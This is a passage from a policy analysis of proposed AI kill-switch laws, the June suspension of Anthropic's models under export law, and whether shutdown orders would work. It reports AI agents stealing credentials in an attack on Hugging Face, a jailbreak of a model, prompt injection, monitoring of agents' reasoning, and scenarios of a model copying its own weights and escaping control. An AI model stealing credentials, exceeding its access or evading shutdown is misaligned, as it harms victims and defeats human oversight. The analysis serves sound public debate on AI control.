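California came close to enacting an off-switch law two years before these bills. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the legislature in August 2024.

The final text of the Senate bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train, and to some expensive modified versions of those models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and any derivatives, such as versions adapted for particular tasks. The duty did not depend on sales or revenue, so it would have applied even to a model the developer used only internally.

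A full shutdown covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights without promising to switch off other people's copies, but the shutdown duty gave no protection against those copies.

The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. Neither the House bill nor, as far as reports show, Kennedy's bill has an equivalent. Such a protocol might have helped at OpenAI in June, when the on-call staff had to decide whether an alert justified stopping a test. The company could have answered that question months earlier, when no one was under pressure to keep the test running. But a developer could have set the conditions for a shutdown so high that they were never met.

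SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or operate a covered model. This would have given a second off-switch in case the developer's own failed, but the bill didn't give California officials an emergency power to order the use of either.

The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The House bill's general penalty would reach $10 million in five days, and its penalty for defying an emergency order would reach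 that in half a day. But California's maximum would have risen with the cost of training, to $100 million for a first violation involving a $1 billion model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. His objections concerned the bill's scope much more than the off-switch.

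Newsom's first argument is hard to reconcile with Paul's concern. A high threshold keeps small companies and ordinary software out of the law, as Paul wants, but it also leaves out any small model that turns out to be dangerous, which is Newsom's objection. A lower threshold could cover such models, but it would also bring in small companies and ordinary software. The House bill tries to manage this by letting CISA revise its definitions every year, which is probably better than a permanent threshold, provided the agency has enough experts to do it well.

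Despite the veto, Illinois and Massachusetts had similar bills pending by March 2025, and New York was about to get one, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models Face Public Safety Curbs Under Bill Introduced in NY* (2025). A summary published by the Massachusetts Legislature describes a bill from state senator Barry Finegold that would require the highest-risk models to have a "killswitch" that can shut down the entire system and "any spinoffs" in cases of catastrophic misuse. If that phrase includes modified copies on other people's computers, no developer could publish a covered model's weights and still comply. California's narrower wording avoids this problem.

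### Shutting down the data center

In May 2026, British MPs proposed an amendment that would provide powers to shut down data centers, whereas the American bills act on the company that made the model.

The clear advantage of a switch at the data center is that the operator can cut the power without the developer's help, so it would still work if the developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its software. It would also stop a stolen or open-weight model running in that building, which an order to the original developer could not do.

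However, it is the bluntest of these designs, because it would also cut off every other customer in the building. Paul's objection about ordinary software therefore applies far more strongly to it than to either American bill. A government could reduce the disruption by ordering the operator to disconnect particular machines, but officials would first have to find out which ones the model was using. The power would also end at the border, so a British order could not stop a model running in Virginia, even if everyone it was harming was in Britain.

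### Revoking an agent's access

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, starts from the position of an organisation that finds an unwanted agent on its network. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported on the bill on 3 September, and the two representatives introduced it on 9 September.

The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, to develop standards and guidance for controlling AI agents. According to Josh Gottheimer's office (2026), in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, these would explain how an organisation can:

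- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the seller's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, for behavior outside their approved limits, and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The federal government has often used its buying power this way, and suppliers that change their products for the government may sell the same version to everyone else. NIST and CISA would also add the standards to existing federal cybersecurity guidance.

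Revoking an agent's access doesn't stop the model, or even the agent, which may carry on working elsewhere. But the organisation under attack can do it immediately, without asking the developer or waiting for an official to decide that an incident has occurred. This would have helped Hugging Face during the July attack, when neither its staff nor DHS would have known which developer to contact.

Identity checks are limited because an agent that breaks into a network will not register itself first. A network could refuse any agent without verified credentials, but OpenAI's agents stole credentials during the attack. Monitoring would help more than the inventory against an intruder with a valid password. The bill is likely to be most useful against a more common problem, an agent that an employee or software supplier has activated without telling security staff.

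Paul's complaint about breadth has some merit here too. The sponsors' description mentions no minimum size, so a small federal contractor with one scheduling agent might have to follow the same rules as a large defense company. But the rules would at least concern the contractor's own network, and NIST could write simpler guidance for small organizations.

The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell internet address services. These companies know the subject well, but they could also profit from new demand for agent security. Infoblox, whose business centers on the domain name system (the internet's address book), particularly welcomes the idea of building the standards on that system. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI support both this bill and the House's AI Kill Switch Act. They evidently see the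 two as compatible, and the bills are designed in ways that would allow Congress to pass both.

### The designs side by side

| Proposal | What it switches off | Who decides | What triggers it | Cost of disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A model, or one user's access to it | The company, or DHS by order | For a DHS order, a covered incident that has already occurred | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
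| AI Emergency Button Act | An AI model sold in the United States | The company | An emergency, in the company's judgment | Unclear |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety protocol | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
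| British amendment | Data centers | The government | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | One agent's access to an organisation's systems | The organisation that runs the network | An unverified agent, or one outside its approved limits | The sponsors mention no fine, but a contractor might lose federal business |

A company that controls its own switch can act on a suspicion, but DHS would have to wait for a covered incident because a government order needs a legal basis. The House bill allows both voluntary and government-ordered shutdowns, but it gives the company no reason to use the switch early and no guidance on when to do so.

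Congress could fill that gap by adding California's written shutdown conditions to the House bill. Each company would have to decide in advance which warning signs would lead it to stop a model, and send the list to CISA. The agency could then challenge conditions that were too weak. After an incident, it could check whether the company had followed its plan, which would be easier than determining whether an AI system had pursued an unintended goal.

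### Brakes, stewardship and an emergency button

Supporters of the House bill often present it as a way to go faster. In the statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network responds to the fear that safety rules will slow American companies down by saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." But drivers use their brakes constantly, whereas DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident.

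Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, speaks of stewardship, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Using that word treats control over AI as a responsibility that comes with building it, which may appeal to conservatives who dislike the word "regulation". Stewardship would also include looking after the switch, so it is odd that the bill does not require companies to test their switches.

Kennedy called a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off", which makes the duty sound as simple and familiar as a stop button on a factory machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no such button exists for AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains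 that the House bill would not create a single button either.

Gottheimer says his bill puts people "back in the driver's seat". That description fits the power to grant and revoke an agent's access reasonably well, but the bill's title overstates what standards can do. In the sponsors' announcement, the executive from Palo Alto Networks calls it the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, which is a more accurate name.

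## Can the government already force a model offline, and what would check such a power?

The federal government has already taken frontier models off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department used export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Lawyers questioned whether that law covers a model that people use only over the internet. The law would also be a poor tool against a model that had escaped its developer's control.

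### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's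 Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until the department sent another letter.

Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on the spot, it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Its older models stayed online.

News reports differ on the reason the letter gave for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick cited the relevant laws but gave no other basis. Reuters, which also obtained the letter, reported that he pointed to possible use of the models by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Both reports could be right if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence of it.

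The evidence apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

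Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a much milder account. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It obeyed the order but said the government should block unsafe models only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

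More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of the House sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with 12 questions about his evidence and standards, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, now sponsor rival bills on emergency powers over AI.

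### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

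On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. According to DW, citing Reuters, his letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson note that Commerce could revisit its decision if Anthropic broke those commitments or if circumstances changed.

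Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

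The same post gives the strongest evidence that the original alarm was exaggerated. Amazon's researchers had obtained working code to exploit one vulnerability, and Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If those results are right, foreign spies without access to Fable 5 could have used another model to produce this exploit. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

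Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

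### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

BIS normally changes its control lists by publishing rules. To act faster, it can send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

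Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went well beyond those countries, requiring the same license for a Canadian nurse as for a Chinese intelligence officer.

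The larger legal problem is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving technology. Fable 5's users never receive its weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The law firm takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

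Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply Commerce could give. A foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a process called distillation. On this view, access to the model gradually becomes access to the technology. The essay finds a weakness in this argument, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code.

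Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. But that theory would support blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

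A court might have settled some of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, not just that they weighed the evidence badly.

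### Why export law suits a rogue model badly

In June, the Commerce Department sent a letter under export law late on a Friday afternoon, and two models were offline by the end of the evening. An official facing a real emergency would want to act that quickly.

The letter caused a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic had no way to tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed it and kept serving Americans. This off-switch will become weaker as identity checks improve.

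Export law would have been even less useful against OpenAI's agents in July, because OpenAI was running them itself. An order like Lutnick's would have barred the company's foreign employees from the models but left its American employees free to continue the test. Rozenshtein warns that restricting a model's weights in this way could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Export law better fits a loss of control in which a model copies its own weights to a server in another country, because the weights would have left the United States without a license. The Commerce Department could try to punish the developer, but a license requirement would not retrieve the weights or stop the copy from running.

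### What other emergency laws could reach

The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president restrict transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury has used it against Russia to ban the supply of some cloud services, so it covers services more clearly than export law does. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States, which would rule out an accident in a Californian laboratory. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's output arguably qualifies, according to the Harvard essay.

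The **Defense Production Act** lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and direct how the company allocates materials, services and facilities. A 2023 order by President Biden used the act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Government lawyers could perhaps argue that the power over facilities lets the president redirect a data center's computers away from a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the act to get things made, and a court would probably be skeptical of using it to stop a model from running. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

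**Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934** comes closest to a literal off-switch. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added that power in 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The president might use it to cut a data center's network connections, which would isolate a hosted model from its users. It is unclear whether the power would extend to the computers inside. In any other national emergency, section 706 covers only radio and similar equipment, so it would do little about a rogue model in peacetime.

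### The 2010 fight over an "internet kill switch"

Section 706 was at the center of a similar argument 16 years ago. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to take protective measures. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would expire after 30 days unless the president extended them.

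Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch", and the name stuck. They feared that a president could cite a vague emergency to silence critics or cut off whole networks. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president broader and cruder powers, and that their bill would make a president less likely to use them.

Egypt's government then cut off most of the country's internet during the protests of January 2011, which made the idea look much worse. The senators introduced a new version that explicitly denied the government any authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither bill, and section 706 remained in force.

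Supporters of the House's AI bill now make much the same argument, that a defined power is safer than an old and vague one. The bill's sponsors chose the name "kill switch" themselves, which has probably helped with publicity but invites the suspicion that hurt the 2010 bill. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published six days after the House bill's introduction, says science fiction scenarios inspired the bill. The 2010 bill was in some ways more careful, because its emergency measures, unlike an order under H.R. 9917, would have ended after a fixed period unless the president renewed them.

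### The danger of political misuse

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike, or threaten to use it to win concessions on something else. Opponents of such a power can find much in the June case to support this concern.

Before the June order, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he addressed his letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder, instead of chief executive Dario Amodei. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that Amodei had been a target of the administration.

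Lutnick's later remarks did little to clarify whether his concern was safety or loyalty. In an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." A regulator concerned only with fixing a safety problem would be more likely to talk about the problem.

There is also evidence against a purely political motive. Amazon's report was real, and Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success. OpenAI also faced government reviews of a new model that month and called the reviews unsustainable. The officials may have been sincerely concerned about hacking and acted on that concern more quickly because they distrusted Anthropic.

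Whatever the motive, the order left other companies with less choice. On 2 June, President Trump had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a similar point in October, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

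The House bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, a different political appointee, a power open to the same abuse. It defines a covered incident so broadly that a Secretary looking for a pretext might find several in the company's own reports. The main protection would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate, which only a court could enforce against the Secretary.

### The cost of a mistake

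An honest official can still make the wrong decision, because the evidence in an emergency will be technical and incomplete, and the people who understand it best will work for the company under suspicion. Officials may also fear blame for a disaster more than blame for an unnecessary shutdown, especially if other people would bear most of the harm from a shutdown.

A mistaken order to suspend a model can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. The June suspension harmed security as well as causing financial losses. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own software before criminals did lost access for two weeks or more. Axios reports that the suspension also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

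The same is true of a mistaken decision to do nothing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash off Indonesia in October 2018. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after a second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the combined death toll to 346. Officials with no power to act couldn't order an unnecessary shutdown, but a necessary one might be delayed.

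Congress could make errors less likely by setting a standard of proof, which H.R. 9917 lacks. A demanding standard, such as clear and convincing evidence, would be hard to meet within hours. Congress might do better to let DHS order a shutdown of a few days on reasonable grounds and require stronger evidence for anything longer. Most mistaken shutdowns would then end within days, and a model that was out of control would stay off.

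### Speech, property and due process

Opponents could also challenge a shutdown order under the Constitution. They could raise a First Amendment objection because people use AI models to write, learn and argue. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled how far it protects a model's answers, but users also have an interest in receiving information. In a related claim, Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its output are informational materials.

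An order that responded to a model's actions, such as breaking into a hospital's network, would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though 170 million Americans used the app to speak and listen. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about data collection, not the opinions on the app. A court should strike down an order to stop a model because of its answers about an election. Congress could make such an order easier to strike down by stating in the bill that DHS may never base an order on the viewpoint of a model's output.

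The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A developer could argue that an order to switch off a model it spent $1 billion training is a taking, but that argument would be hard to win, at least for a short shutdown. Governments often restrict dangerous property without paying, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building ban at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Congress can still provide more compensation than the Constitution requires. Section 706 provides "just compensation" to the owner of a communications facility that the president closes, whereas H.R. 9917 provides none, even if a court later finds that the order was a mistake.

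Due process usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes something away. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies if a fair hearing follows. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing first, because the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors had been wrong. The House bill's lack of a prior hearing is therefore probably constitutional. It is less clear whether the later review would come soon enough to matter.

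A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months. If it is offline for two of them while a court reviews the order, its developer could win the case and still lose most of its customers. H.R. 9917 would not automatically pause an order during the case, but federal appeals courts can generally do so, and the bill does not remove that power. A developer with strong evidence could ask for a pause on the first day.

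The developer's customers could not use the bill to challenge an order, because it gives only the company that receives the order a right to petition or appeal. In June, a customer sued while Anthropic negotiated. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer not to challenge an order. Congress could let customers who suffer serious harm bring or join a challenge, with some limit to prevent thousands of separate cases.

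### Would a statute restrain officials more than a letter?

Supporters of a new law can accept most of these objections and still argue that they strengthen the case for one. The government has already shown that it will take a model offline without a law written for that purpose, so Congress can't prevent such shutdowns by declining to pass one.

Compared with Lutnick's letter, the House bill would add a specific trigger, consultation, a proportionality rule, a report to Congress and a direct route to an appeals court. In June, Commerce consulted no other department and negotiated the end of the order in private. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies now come in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

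Before the bill existed, Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set meaningful standards if the federal government was going to switch frontier models on and off. A few days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A skeptic can answer that a legal basis makes a power easier to use. The risk of an embarrassing defeat in court may discourage officials from stretching export law to issue some bad orders, but once Congress has written a procedure, following it becomes routine. The worry is reasonable, but Lutnick issued his order despite the legal doubt, and he never had to defend it before a judge.

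The more serious weakness is that H.R. 9917 adds a power but leaves the existing ones in place, so BIS could still send "is informed" letters. If there were no covered incident, or DHS did not want to report to Congress, the administration could ask Commerce to use export law instead. The new checks would apply only when officials chose to use the bill's power.

When Congress regulated national security wiretaps inside the United States in 1978, it declared the new procedures the "exclusive means" of conducting them, so that presidents could not fall back on vaguer powers. The House bill could include a similar clause for orders that make an American developer withdraw a hosted model from American users. Commerce could still stop a company from sending its weights to China. Without such a clause, the statute would only partly restrain the government, which could still turn to other powers.

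### How regulators ground aircraft and close reactors

Officials already have power to stop other dangerous technologies without a prior hearing, and Congress could borrow from the rules they follow.

The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if it decides that an emergency exists and safety requires it. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to answer. If it disagrees with the FAA, the suspension stops during the full appeal, and the board must decide that appeal within 60 days.

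H.R. 9917 has the same two time limits, but it sends the petition to the Secretary who issued the order. An official who has just publicly shut down a model is unlikely to announce within a week that the order was a mistake. Congress could instead require petitions to go to an independent panel with technical staff, which would cost little and might reassure people who distrust whichever party is in power.

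The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, although there had been no accident. Under the commission's current rules, a plant's owner can ask a hearing officer to lift an order's immediate effect by arguing that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

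| Power | What officials must find | Who reviews the emergency first | Time limit for that review |
|---|---|---|---|
| House AI bill (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary who issued the order | Five days, after which silence means refusal |
| FAA suspension of an airline's certificate | An emergency exists, and safety requires immediate action | An independent board | Five days |
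| Nuclear Regulatory Commission order | Public health, safety or interest requires immediate action | A hearing officer who did not issue the order | No fixed number of days, but the officer must act quickly |

Aviation and nuclear regulators can act before anyone is hurt. In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight, although nobody had died. DHS would have to wait for a covered incident, so its power to issue an order would be narrower. But once it had issued one, the company would have weaker protection than an airline or a power company.

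The comparison has limits, because airlines and nuclear plants need a license to operate. Their regulators have inspectors on site, decades of accident data and detailed standards for when an aircraft or reactor is safe to use again. The FAA could tell airlines which bolts and fittings to inspect on each MAX 9 before it flew again. Nobody has an equivalent checklist for an AI model that has concealed its actions. CISA would have to judge whether the developer had fixed the fault or taught the model to hide it better, and for now it would depend heavily on the developer's own tests.

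## Would a shutdown order work in practice?

A shutdown order would probably stop a hosted model within hours, but it might do almost nothing to stop a model whose weights are outside the developer's control. The outcome depends mainly on how many organisations hold a copy and whether officials can find them and make them comply.

### A hosted model on the developer's own servers

When a developer runs every copy of a model on its own servers, the government knows whom to contact and the company's staff can reach every machine. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter in June, so a large developer can withdraw a model quickly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that most AI laboratories have ways to stop their systems but that lawmakers may need to require them, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează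 de unul singur”*.

To shut a model down completely, the developer has to close the public website, refuse new requests, end the tasks already under way, and stop the copies that its own researchers use. It also has to change the settings of its server management software, which normally restarts any program that fails. Versions adapted for particular customers may run under other names. The developer could work through an accurate list of these copies quickly, but without one it might think it had finished while a copy was still running.

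The problem is therefore mainly organizational. Someone with the authority to interrupt a very profitable product has to be on duty at all hours and willing to do it. OpenAI's staff had the means to stop the agents behind the 27 June alert and decided not to. Axios reports that the company has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

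An order from DHS would also settle who has the authority to stop the model, because nobody at the company would have to justify the lost revenue. But stopping a model does not undo what its agents have already done. Stolen passwords work until the victims change them, and ordinary programs that an agent started on someone else's computer may keep running. DHS would therefore have to warn the victims as well as instruct the developer.

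### A model served through several cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud platforms. In some of these arrangements the cloud company runs the model and manages the customers' accounts, so the developer cannot switch everything off by itself.

Suppose a developer sells a model directly and through three cloud platforms. A shutdown order would require four companies to stop it, each with its own staff and records. If three finish within an hour and the fourth takes until the next morning, the model stays available all night.

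H.R. 9917 does not clearly address this situation. A cloud company that earned at least $500 million from reselling the technology might itself be a covered entity, in which case DHS could send it a separate order. DHS might have no authority over a smaller reseller, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with that company. Developers could solve much of the problem by writing a deadline for emergency withdrawal into every such contract. Congress could also let a single order bind every company that hosts the model on the developer's behalf.

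Copies on rented machines are harder to find, because a customer who rents the bare computers usually doesn't have to tell the cloud company which model they run. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. With such records, officials would at least know where to start looking.

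### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so an order could still limit their use after they have been downloaded if Congress let DHS stop American cloud companies from offering them as a service. The order could not recall copies already on private machines.

When a House of Lords committee asked executives from Microsoft and Meta whether an unsafe model could be recalled, they avoided the question, according to PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*.

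Open-weight models also limit what an order against a hosted model can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that is still roughly right, and DHS stopped a hosted model because criminals were using it to break into banks, the criminals might be able to download an equally capable open model within a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. The order would still give banks some months to repair their software.

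A control built into the chips could in principle stop a downloaded copy of a model from running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, Axios reports. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them harder to tamper with, and every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. The proposal would do little about ordinary chips already in use. It would also give whoever issued the authorisations far more power than H.R. 9917 gives DHS, so the objections about political misuse would apply more strongly.

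### A model whose weights have left the developer's control

A thief could copy a model's weights, or the model could copy them to an outside computer without permission. Either way, the copy would still work even if the developer fully obeyed a shutdown order.

A stolen model would be an easier problem than one operating by itself, because the police can look for a person. The thief would also need many expensive chips to run a frontier model at scale, which narrows the search. A model operating by itself would need computers too, and American officials could ask their owners to disconnect them. But officials would first have to find the machines, and might need help from several foreign governments. If the model was still spreading, they would have more machines to find with each hour of delay.

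Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, also doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. An off-switch law would help mainly by getting a company to act while the weights were still on its servers.

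The measures that remain after an AI escapes are drastic. RAND's Michael Vermeer has examined three: using another AI system against the rogue one, shutting down the internet, and destroying electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion. He says the world is unprepared for a malicious AI spread across the globe, according to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a summary of an article in Vox.

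In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. Planning a response makes sense only for the first kind, so he recommends preparations that would keep an incident from becoming irrecoverable. One is to give people a physical way to shut down energy facilities quickly, so that a rogue system could not override the shutdown through software. These preparations would cost much more than a developer's off-switch and would involve many industries besides AI.

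### Bill Gates's objection

Gates thinks the kill-switch debate focuses on the wrong danger. He points out that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he told NBC in September that the discussion "shows how nontechnical various people are", Giella reports. He thinks the urgent risk is people who use AI to do harm, especially with biological weapons. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he wants the government to require monitoring, safeguards, and records that show the authorities how people use the models.

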